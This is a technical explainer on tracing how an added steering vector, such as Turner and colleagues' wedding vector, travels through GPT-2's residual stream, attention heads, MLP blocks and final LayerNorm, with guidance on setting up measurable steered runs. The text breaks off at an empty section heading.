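# Tracing a steering vector through the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2

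## What GPT-2 computes and what a steering vector changes

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write, it picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs again. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the model's internal state during a run to change what the model writes, without changing the weights or the prompt.

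In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built a vector of this kind from the word "weddings" and added it at one layer of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. When they added it at the most effective layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

That result covers only the input and the output. A circuit-level explanation would also have to account for the dozens of layers between them. It would identify the components that read the vector, describe what each one writes in response, and measure how those additions raise "wedding" above other words. Nobody appears to have published a complete account of this kind for GPT-2, though many of the parts exist separately.

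### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them, and it reads at most 1,024 at a time, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. For the token $t_i$ at position $i$, the model looks up a learned vector in its embedding matrix $W_E$ and adds a second learned vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position:

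$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

Instead of adding a position vector, most newer models use rotary embeddings, which bring in position only when attention compares two tokens (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). In GPT-2, position information is in the same vector that a steering vector will later change.

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP block (a small two-layer network, also called a feed-forward network):

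$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h a^{l,h}(\text{LN}(x^l))$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + m^l(\text{LN}(x^{l,\text{mid}}))$$

Here $a^{l,h}$ is head $h$ of layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the MLP block. Heads move information between positions, while the MLP block processes each position separately. LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Radford and colleagues placed it at the input of each block, so it rescales each component's input without changing the stream. The final stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and every component's output.

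*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. The paper also reports tentative evidence that some heads and neurons do this by reading a direction and writing its negative, so a steering vector added at layer 6 may no longer be there at layer 11.

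After the last layer, the model applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Under the default settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the embedding and unembedding share weights, so a token's output direction, written $u_w$ below, is the same vector as its input embedding.

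GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The 2019 paper by Radford and colleagues gives their layers and widths but not their head counts. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) gives the head counts and the parameter counts below. The 2019 paper reported slightly lower parameter counts (117M for the smallest model), so the same model appears under two labels in the literature.

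| Size | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of the stream | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 124M |
| medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 355M |
| large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 | 774M |
| XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 | about 1.6B |

### Inside a head and inside an MLP block

A head does two things that the mathematics keeps apart. It decides how much position $i$ should attend to each earlier position $j$ (and to itself), and it decides what to carry over from there. Leaving out bias terms, and writing $x$ for the stream after LayerNorm:

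$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query of position $i$ is $W_Q x_i$, and the key and value of position $j$ are $W_K x_j$ and $W_V x_j$. Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit and $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends.

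The 64 under the root is the width of a single head, which is the same in all four sizes of GPT-2 (768 / 12 = 64 and 1,600 / 25 = 64). The OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head is 768 by 768, but it reads from only 64 dimensions of the stream and writes to only 64. A steering vector orthogonal to the dimensions a head reads has no effect on what that head carries. In GPT-2 small, a random direction has on average one twelfth of its squared length within those 64 dimensions.

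The MLP block consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron $j$ has a key weight $k_j$, which it compares with the stream, and a value weight $v_j$, which it writes back in proportion to how strongly it fires:

$$m(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x + b_j)\, v_j$$

A neuron's key and value weights are unrelated to an attention head's keys and values, although the literature uses the same words for both. The function $g$ is GELU, which is near zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves clearly positive ones almost unchanged.

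### Measuring the output

A logit means little on its own, because adding the same amount to all 50,257 logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. Researchers therefore mostly measure a logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate next token minus that of another. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on sentences that stop just before a name. In one of them, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", so the measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

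The exponential of a logit difference is the ratio of the two probabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a nearly identical average for the same task, 3.55, and interprets this as the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It also rescales the logit difference so that the average on corrupted inputs (−3.55) becomes 0 and the average on normal inputs becomes 1. A model that gives both names equal probability therefore scores 0.5, which should not be read as half the normal ability.

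Wang and colleagues also found that the right name received only 49% of the probability on average. Comparing two names does not measure the probability that went to other tokens, roughly half of the total. Likewise, a steering vector that raises "wedding" and "marriage" equally leaves the logit difference between them unchanged, however much it changes the text. What a trace can find therefore depends on which two tokens are compared.

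A second tool, the logit lens, applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions tend to approach the final one gradually, and those from early layers are often nonsense. The lens detects only what already points along output directions, so a word the model will copy from earlier in the text can stay invisible until the last few layers, even though the model must already represent it somewhere. For the same reason, a steering vector that decodes to gibberish at the injection layer may still steer the model through later components.

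### Circuits, and why researchers still use GPT-2

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of a given behaviour. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. To test it, they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences that had the same form but three unrelated names, and checked that the model still did the task.

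Some of the 26 heads, such as 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero), attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its score. Others act earlier and change the queries of these heads so that the heads attend less to "John". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary". The circuit failed the hardest of the paper's own tests, and it doesn't explain the role of the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

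Researchers understand some of GPT-2's behaviours better than most behaviours of most models, which partly explains why a model from 2019 remains in use. OpenAI published the code and the weights, so anyone can add a vector at any layer and record the activity of every attention head. The small version runs on an ordinary processor. The *Model Selection Guide*, a handbook on a personal website, calls the GPT-2 family the most studied in interpretability. This is one practitioner's judgement rather than a count, but it seems fair to say that GPT-2's circuits are probably the best mapped of any language model.

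GPT-2 also has unusually rich supporting material. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists at least six releases of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into a large set of more interpretable directions. Newer work includes *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (ICLR 2026), which removes LayerNorm from every GPT-2 size by fine-tuning, partly because LayerNorm makes components harder to study separately. This raises XL's cross-entropy loss by 0.03.

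The Mary-and-John circuit is so well known that an automated tool that "discovers" it may only be reproducing its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists its heads by number, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Findings from GPT-2 also may not hold in a current model, because GPT-2 is small and uses an older method of encoding position.

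### The steering equation and the routes it opens

Steering itself is one addition. At the injection layer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream $h$ at chosen positions with

$$h \to h + \alpha s$$

where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

One common way to obtain $s$ is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and subtract, giving $s = h(p_+) - h(p_-)$. Turner and colleagues do this with pairs such as "Love" and "Hate", padding the shorter prompt to match the longer one. The subtraction actually gives one vector per token position, and they add each to the matching position of the new prompt. This method requires two forward passes, but the vector also includes any unintended differences between the two prompts.

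The other usual way replaces each prompt with a set and subtracts the averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h(n)$$

$P$ might hold a few hundred positive film reviews and $N$ as many negative ones, with $h$ taken at the last token of each. Random differences in wording tend to average out, but systematic differences between the two sets remain, including unintended ones. If the positive reviews end more often in an exclamation mark, the vector will partly encode exclamation marks.

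To see what the addition changes, run the model twice on the same tokens, with the vector and without it, and subtract. Because the stream is a sum, the difference just before the final LayerNorm, at a position where the experimenter added the vector, is exactly

$$\Delta x = \alpha s + \sum_{l \ge \ell}\left(\sum_h \Delta a^{l,h} + \Delta m^l\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the injection layer and each $\Delta$ is a component's output in the steered run minus its output in the unsteered one. With the vector added before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the sum has 72 heads and 6 MLP blocks in it. In XL, again before layer 6, it has 1,050 heads and 42 MLP blocks. Every term got there by one of a few routes.

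**Direct effect.** The term $\alpha s$ reaches the end of the residual stream without passing through any other component. It shifts the logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$ by $\alpha\, s \cdot (u_a - u_b)$, up to the rescaling in the final LayerNorm. This direct effect exists only at positions where the experimenter added the vector. Turner and colleagues add their wedding vector at a subset of positions, so it can influence predictions at later positions only through attention.

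**Through values.** If the attention weights stay fixed, a head that attends from position $i$ to a steered position $j$ writes an extra $A_{ij}\,\alpha\, W_O W_V s$ at position $i$, again up to LayerNorm. The vector $W_O W_V s$, called the steering value vector, can point in quite a different direction from $s$.

A steering vector can also act **through queries and keys**. It changes the attention weights, so the head moves different information from different positions, and the head's output need not resemble $s$. The Mary-and-John circuit normally uses the same mechanism, as the heads that suppress "John" do so by changing another head's queries.

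Again ignoring LayerNorm, the steering vector shifts the input of each MLP neuron by $\alpha\, k_j \cdot s$. How much this changes the neuron's output depends on its original input. A shift of +2 moves an input of −3 to −1, which barely changes the output (from −0.004 to −0.16), but it moves an input of 0 to 2, which raises the output from 0 to 1.95. The original input depends on the prompt, so the same steering vector can activate different neurons in different sentences.

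The vector can also act through several heads and MLP blocks in sequence. For example, an MLP block in layer 7 may transform the vector into an output that a head in layer 9 copies to a later position, where it alters the queries of a head in layer 10.

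## Set up a steered run that can be traced

The number of these routes a trace has to follow depends on five choices in setting up the steered run: the contrast pair, the injection layer, the coefficient, the token positions and the outcome to measure. A trace needs an effect large enough to measure but simple enough to divide among components, whereas most steering experiments are designed to change the text as much as possible.

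The best-documented method in GPT-2 is Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues used for their wedding vector in GPT-2 XL. It has five steps:

1. Take two prompts, $p_+$ and $p_-$, and pad the shorter one on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer $\ell$, at every position.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, which gives one difference vector per position.
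4. Multiply the differences by the coefficient $\alpha$.
5. Run the model on a new prompt up to layer $\ell$, add the differences starting at a chosen position, and let the forward pass continue.

The software puts an end-of-text token in front of every prompt. Both recordings therefore have the same vector at position 0, so the difference there is zero and the steering starts at position 1.

### The contrast pair

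For the wedding vector, $p_+$ is " weddings" and $p_-$ is a single space. The leading space in " weddings" matters because GPT-2's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows. This makes " weddings" one token, while "Weddings" without the space splits into "W", "edd" and "ings", so the vector would cover three positions. The wedding vector changes the stream at exactly one position, which is very convenient for a trace because all its effects on later text must start there.

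The choice of $p_-$ matters. When Turner and colleagues added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", GPT-2 still continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a string of insults, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" produced affectionate text. This is probably because any single recording contains a large component that GPT-2's activations share regardless of the text. Adding three times the "Love" recording also adds three times that component, while subtracting a second recording removes most of it. But some of the failure may come from the settings, since the failed example used layer 10 and a coefficient of 3, while the team found layer 6 best for love.

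They also report that repeated spaces work best as a neutral $p_-$ and that the end-of-text token works notably poorly. Some pairs failed for other reasons. One described a rule (follow the word "goose" with a scream) but produced broken text about dying. It seems sensible to trace a vector for a simple topic first. Weddings are one option, and single-token vectors for a range of topics made GPT-2 XL discuss the target topic 5 to 20% more often, except for "art".

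### The injection layer

To find the best layer for the wedding vector, the team injected it before each layer in turn, using the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and a coefficient of 1. They sampled 200 continuations of 40 tokens per layer and counted uses of nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". The vector already worked at the first layer. The success rate rose until layer 6, where it exceeded 90%, and then declined.

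Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, which is earlier than usually advised. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends steering in the middle layers for many concepts. The best layer also depends on the content. A conspiracy-theory vector worked better at layer 23, and the team guesses that more abstract content needs a later layer.

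Injecting at an earlier layer leaves more components to trace. An injection before layer 6 might get a response from 1,050 heads and 42 MLP blocks, compared with 800 and 32 for layer 16, and 625 and 25 for layer 23. A later layer may therefore be the better choice even if its effect is somewhat weaker, as long as the effect is still clear.

Layer 16 has good evidence behind it, because Turner and colleagues used it for their perplexity test. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text, so a lower value means better prediction. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding-related words, and compared GPT-2 XL's perplexity on the sentences with and without the vector. They also compared the vector with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. Each number is the modified perplexity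 divided by the original:

| | Wedding-related sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding vector, layer 16, coefficient 1 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The two methods improve prediction on wedding text about equally, but the extra word makes prediction on unrelated text 13% worse and the vector doesn't. This is decent evidence that the vector doesn't merely act like an invisible extra token. The vector also had a negligible effect on GPT-2 XL's answers to general-knowledge questions.

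A breakdown by token shows which outputs a trace could explain. On average, the vector made "bride" about five times as likely and "wedding" 2.8 times as likely. It also roughly doubled the probability of "08" and "OG", for no obvious reason. The team conjectures that GPT-2 represents these last two tokens in directions that overlap with wedding-related ones.

### The coefficient

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that most token probabilities rise, peak and then fall as the steering coefficient grows. Experiments on eleven language models, from a small GPT-style one to modern ones, showed the same pattern.

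The reason is easiest to see for a vector that goes straight to the unembedding, ignoring LayerNorm. Write $m_w = u_w \cdot s$ for the amount by which the vector raises the logit of token $w$ per unit of $\alpha$. Then

$$\frac{d \ln p_w}{d\alpha} = m_w - \sum_v p_v\, m_v$$

A token's probability rises only while its slope exceeds the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose "wedding" has a slope of 2, "marriage" a slope of 1 and every other token a slope of 0, and the first two start at 1% each. "Marriage" rises to 4.8% at $\alpha \approx 2.3$ but falls back to 1.7% at $\alpha = 4$, because "wedding" takes up most of the probability. Someone who measured only the probability of "marriage" at $\alpha = 4$ would conclude that the vector barely affects it. The logit difference between "marriage" and an unrelated token rises by exactly 1 per unit of $\alpha$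 throughout, which is a good reason to prefer it.

A very small coefficient can also be a problem, because the output may hardly change and a trace would then mostly measure noise. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the layer-6 activations of GPT-2 small along various directions and measured the change in the output by its KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Along the directions they extended from sparse-autoencoder errors, the output typically hardly changed at first, then changed roughly in proportion to the length of the push.

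Steering that is too strong can overwhelm the prompt. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector works in GPT-2 XL at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, even though it is then nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that only about a tenth of what later layers receive at those positions comes from the prompt. LayerNorm rescales the total, which helps explain why the text stays readable. But a vector from a sentence-length wedding pair, added at layer 20 with a coefficient of 100, produced broken sentences. In newer models, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a trait peaks at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises.

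The coefficient may also explain an odd result about the vector's dimensions. Turner and colleagues added only the first $n$ of the wedding vector's 1,600 dimensions, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, and sampled 100 continuations for each of six prompts. Wedding words became more frequent fairly smoothly as $n$ grew, although the team had expected half a vector to point in a completely different direction. If a vector's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, the half-vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with the original, an angle of only 45 degrees.

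For one prompt, though, the first 1,120 dimensions produced more wedding words than all 1,600. The team took this as a sign that the wedding feature lines up with particular coordinates. A simpler possible explanation is that the full vector steers too strongly. Dropping 30% of the dimensions also shortens the vector by about 16%, so if a coefficient of 4 is already too large for that prompt, the shorter vector would produce more wedding words. Rescaling the truncated vectors to full length would distinguish between the two explanations.

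### The token positions

Activation Addition, as originally used, changes only the first few positions of the prompt, while many later methods add one vector at every position. These are different experiments, so a trace of one can't replace a trace of the other.

Take a head in the first layer after the injection, and ignore LayerNorm and any change in the attention weights. If every position has the vector, the head at position $i$ writes an extra

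$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \alpha\, W_O W_V s = \alpha\, W_O W_V s$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. The head writes the steering value vector at full strength wherever it attends, a point that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) makes for a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If only position 1 has the vector, the head writes $A_{i1}\,\alpha\, W_O W_V s$ instead. A head that gives position 1 a twentieth of its attention then writes a twentieth as much, and a head that ignores position 1 writes nothing. So with the wedding vector, a component list will favour heads that happen to look back at the start of the prompt. With every position steered, those same heads may be nothing special.

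Steering one position also changes that position's key, so later positions may attend to it more or less than before. When every position is steered, the change in the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. Softmax cancels that amount, so the attention weights change mainly because the queries shift.

Steering every position also adds a direct effect at the end of the prompt. The wedding vector has no such effect because it changes only position 1.

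Turner and colleagues found that steering is stronger at later positions, but changing the last position reliably breaks the syntax of what follows. They suspect that a change there prevents the model from integrating the vector through attention. They therefore exclude predictions made at steered positions from their measurements. By contrast, *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes experiments that inject a vector at the final prompt token, about two thirds of the way through the model.

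Other designs steer only the generated text. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) leaves the whole prompt unsteered, so the first generated token is the same as without the vector. The logit difference between the steered and unsteered runs at the end of that prompt would be exactly zero, even if the method worked well later.

Coefficients don't carry over between designs either. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used coefficients of up to 3 in a Gemma model when steering all tokens, up to 5 for all prompt tokens and up to 50 for the last prompt token alone. In a LLaMA model, it used up to 80 for the last prompt token alone.

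### The outcome

Counting wedding words in sampled text is a good way to show that steering works, but the count is a poor outcome to trace. Once the steered and unsteered runs produce different tokens, their later inputs differ too. A head's output may then change because of the vector or because of the different text, so subtracting one run from the other no longer isolates the vector's effect. The perplexity test avoids this problem by using the same sentences in both runs.

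The simplest traceable outcome is a logit difference at one position of a fixed text. The prompt should allow both candidate tokens. "I went up to my friend and said" is a bad choice in this respect, since a comma or a quotation mark naturally comes next and "wedding" makes no sense there. A prompt such as "This weekend we are all going to a" would be more suitable, with the logit of " wedding" minus that of " concert" as the outcome. The effect of steering is then

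$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference in each run.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also uses this measure and adds two useful checks. The first is to compute the share of prompts for which $\Delta m$ is negative, meaning that the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. An average can hide many such prompts, and tracing the average would then mix two opposite effects. The second is to plot the mean logit difference over seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a line. If the points lie far from the line, the list of important components may well change with the coefficient.

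### Random vectors as a control

Adding any large enough vector changes the output, so a trace needs a comparison that shows which changes are specific to the steering vector. Turner and colleagues drew a random vector from a normal distribution and scaled it to match the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each position. With a coefficient of 1, the random vector had little visible effect on the text. With a coefficient of 10, the text changed noticeably but was about as coherent as usual.

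They also ran dozens of prompts and found that the random vector changed the output distribution more than the anger vector did. They interpret this to mean that the anger vector has more targeted effects. That may be right, but a KL divergence adds up changes to all tokens and doesn't show whether those changes relate to anger. A logit difference between an angry and a calm token would test the claim directly.

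Lee and Heimersheim found a seemingly opposite result in GPT-2 small. Over about 2 million tokens of web text, fully random directions changed the output less than differences between two real activations or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a fully random vector mostly misses those directions. The two results can both be true, since the experiments differ in model, layer and positions, and one particular anger vector needn't behave like the average difference. Still, a random vector matched only in length appears to be a weak control, at least in GPT-2 small.

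A steering vector from a contrast pair is the difference between two activations, so a fairer comparison would be the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the steering vector's length. This comparison should be used alongside the random vectors. One draw of either kind is not enough, but a hundred draws can show whether a head's response to the steering vector is outside the range that arbitrary vectors produce.

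### Transplants, a first attempt at localisation

All of this concerns what happens after the injection, but the layers before the recording point also helped to compute the steering vector. Turner and colleagues investigated their contribution by recording the "Anger" minus "Calm" difference at one layer and adding it at another. They always added it before layer 20, with the prompt "I think you're a".

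When they recorded the difference at layer 20 too, which is ordinary Activation Addition, the sampled continuation was a stream of obscene insults. When they recorded it at layer 0, where it contains only token embeddings, the sample showed very slight anger at most, mildly accusing the reader of lying. With the layer-2 difference, some continuations insulted the reader and others complimented them. The team concluded that layers 0 to 19 build most of the anger vector, and that layers 0 and 1 already build a substantial part of it. However, according to the team, neither the layer-0 nor the layer-2 difference would have had much effect with the shorter prompt "I think you're". The layer-20 difference works with both prompts.

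Because the residual stream is a sum, it's possible to state exactly what the layer-0 transplant tests. Writing $s^{20}$ and $s^0$ for the differences recorded at the two layers,

$$s^{20} = s^0 + \sum_{l<20}\left(\sum_h \delta a^{l,h} + \delta m^l\right)$$

where each $\delta$ is a component's output on "Anger" minus its output on "Calm". Adding $s^0$ at layer 20 is the same as keeping the embedding part of the vector and deleting everything the first 20 layers wrote. The result suggests that the embedding part, at the size it really has, does little by itself.

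The direction of $s^0$ may still be useful at layer 20, since the layer-0 vector may have been too short to have much effect. Early activations have much smaller norms than later ones, and the researchers found a large jump between layers 0 and 2. When they multiplied the layer-2 difference by about 2.9, roughly matching its length to that of the layer-20 difference, it became more effective but still seemed weaker than the original. They judged these effects by reading sampled continuations, without scoring them.

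GPT-2 splits "Anger" and "Calm" into two tokens each, so the layer-0 difference consists of "Ang" minus "Cal" at one position and "er" minus "m" at the next. These fragments carry little information about anger until some layer combines them. Layers 0 and 1 may therefore mostly be combining fragments into words, and a single-token pair might give a different result.

A norm-matched control would settle most of this. The control records the difference between " weddings" and a space at layers 0, 2 and 16, rescales the first two vectors to the length of the third, and adds each before layer 16 on a few hundred fixed prompts. If the rescaled embedding moves the logit difference as much as the layer-16 vector does, the embedding already had the right content and was only too small. If its effect is no larger than that of random vectors of the same length, the early layers must have computed something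 that the later layers need. *Steering Awareness* uses a similar rescaling, for much the same reason, to compare extraction methods.

Even the second outcome would not show what the early layers do. The wedding vector works when injected before the first layer, so the embedding evidently contains enough for the rest of the network to build on. The early layers might add new associations, such as brides and honeymoons, or they might just re-encode the same word in a form that later layers read. Telling these apart requires looking at what individual components write.

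### Checklist for a traceable run

- **Fixed tokens.** Feed both runs the same text, and don't let either of them generate. Note the contrast pair, layer, coefficient and exact positions, since changing any of these makes it a new experiment.
- **A logit difference that steering moves.** Choose two tokens that both fit the prompt. Check the effect on many prompts before tracing any of them, and count how many move the wrong way.
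- **Random vectors of equal norm.** Match the length at each position and add them at the same positions as the steering vector. Use many draws, and include some differences between unrelated prompts.
- **Several coefficients, including negative ones.** Trace at more than one value within the range where the logit difference grows steadily, and treat a component that matters at only one of them with suspicion.

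## Separate the direct effect from the effect through later layers

An experimenter can measure the steering vector's effect by running GPT-2 on the same tokens with and without it and taking the change in a logit difference. Because the residual stream is a sum, that change can be divided exactly between the steering vector itself and the later heads and MLP blocks whose outputs it changes. The final LayerNorm complicates the division because it isn't linear.

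### The change in the final stream

In both runs, every layer adds the outputs of its heads and its MLP block to the stream. Subtracting the unsteered run from the steered one therefore gives, at each position,

$$\Delta x^{l+1} = \Delta x^l + \sum_h \Delta a^{l,h} + \Delta m^l$$

The difference between the two runs is zero until the injection layer $\ell$, where the experimenter sets it to $\alpha s$. Summing over the layers from there on gives the same $\Delta x$ as before, which is $\alpha s$ plus the change in every later component's output. The embeddings and bias terms cancel because they are the same in both runs. At positions before the first steered one, every term is zero because GPT-2's heads attend only to current and earlier positions. At later positions where the vector isn't added, $\Delta x$ includes only the changes in the components' outputs.

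The recorded terms should add up to the recorded difference, to within rounding error. If they don't, one of the recordings probably comes from the wrong place. It's easy to be off by one layer when copying settings between papers, because Turner and colleagues inject before a layer, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) records the stream after it.

### What the final LayerNorm does to the sum

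The final LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that everything except the division by $\sigma$ can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

To do this for tokens $a$ and $b$, take the difference between their unembedding rows, $u_a - u_b$, multiply it entry by entry by $\gamma$ and subtract the mean of the result. Call this vector $u$, and let $r$ be the final stream minus its own mean. Writing LD for the logit difference,

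$$\text{LD} = \frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma} + c$$

where the constant $c$ comes from $\beta$ and is the same in both runs. With primes for the steered run, and $r' = r + \Delta r$,

$$\Delta\text{LD} = \frac{u \cdot r'}{\sigma'} - \frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma} = \frac{u \cdot \Delta r}{\sigma'} + u \cdot r\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The term with $\Delta r$ measures the effect of the change in the residual stream. It splits into one dot product for the steering vector and one for the change in each later component's output. The term with $r$ measures the effect of LayerNorm dividing the original residual stream by a different number. This rescaling can change the logit difference even if no part of $\Delta r$ favours either token.

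Suppose that $u \cdot r = 4$ and $\sigma = 2$, so the unsteered logit difference is 2 (leaving out $c$). Steering raises $\sigma$ to 2.5 and contributes +4 to $u \cdot \Delta r$, as follows:

| Source | Contribution to $u \cdot \Delta r$ | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, directly | +3 | 3 / 2.5 = +1.2 |
| Later heads | +2 | 2 / 2.5 = +0.8 |
| Later MLP blocks | −1 | −1 / 2.5 = −0.4 |
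| Rescaling of the original content | none | 4 × (1/2.5 − 1/2) = −0.4 |
| Total | +4 | +1.2 |

The new logit difference is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. The later layers do have an effect, and the direct contribution equals the total only because the other three rows cancel.

Researchers often skip the rescaling. In direct logit attribution, the usual way to estimate how much a component directly raises a token's score, they multiply the component's output by the unembedding and keep $\sigma$ at its recorded value. With $\sigma = 2$, the three sources in the example would contribute 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which add up to 2.0, but the true change is 1.2.

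This error can be large. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate for every head in GPT-2 small with the exact result of subtracting the head's output before the final LayerNorm. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. The 49% figure may not carry over to a logit difference, because they scored the correct next token's logit and the rescaling error depends on the size of the score. A steering trace can avoid the approximation because it records $\sigma$ in both runs.

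### Rescaling can look like steering

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derived an equivalent formula for experiments that remove a head instead of adding a vector. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides the remaining content by a smaller number and amplifies it. They estimate that this offsets around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure directional rather than precise.

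Steering, by contrast, usually lengthens the stream and shrinks the contribution of what was already there, unless the added vector points against the stream. If the added vector is at right angles to $r$ and three quarters as long, $\sigma$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, as in the example.

If "wedding" starts 3 logits behind "concert" and $\sigma$ grows by a factor of 1.25, the gap shrinks to 2.4. "Wedding" gains 0.6 logits on "concert" without any wedding-related content reaching the unembedding. A random vector that lengthens the final stream as much would have the same effect. It is therefore useful to report rescaling separately and to choose two tokens that are nearly tied in the unsteered run, because rescaling barely changes a small gap.

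Some components act mainly through the scale. GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block, which have large weights but affect all logits about equally. Their contribution to $u \cdot \Delta r$ is close to zero, so they would hardly appear in the table above, yet they change how confident the model is. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the inputs of three such neurons with their averages, prediction got worse in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm. If a steering vector activates one of these neurons, the effect will be counted under rescaling and not attributed to any component.

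There is also some arbitrariness in the split. An equally exact formula divides the new material by the old scale and applies the rescaling to the whole steered stream:

$$\Delta\text{LD} = \frac{u \cdot \Delta r}{\sigma} + u \cdot r'\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this gives +2.0 for the new material and −0.8 for rescaling, instead of +1.6 and −0.4. The total and the ranking of components stay the same, but shares of the total change. Anyone claiming that the heads account for two thirds of an effect therefore needs to state which formula they used.

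### A contribution is not a cause

The table lists each change under the component that wrote it last. Suppose the heads' +2 all comes from head 10.4. That head may have responded directly to the steering vector, or the MLP block in layer 7 may have turned the vector into something that 10.4 then copied. The table would be the same in both cases, with nothing for the layer-7 block, because that block's own output doesn't point towards either token.

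Attribution therefore favours late components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing whole early layers from a 32-layer language model had a large total effect on the output but almost no direct effect, while the effect of removing very late layers was almost entirely direct. An early component in GPT-2 could be essential to a steering vector's effect and still have an attribution score near zero.

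The direct term needs similar care. Rushing and Nanda describe erasure, in which one component raises a logit by $x$ and a later component responds by lowering it, for example by $0.7x$. The −1 from the MLP blocks in the example might be erasure of the steering vector's +3, in which case the two should be counted together, or it might be a response to the heads' output. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention.

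### Hold the later layers at their unsteered values

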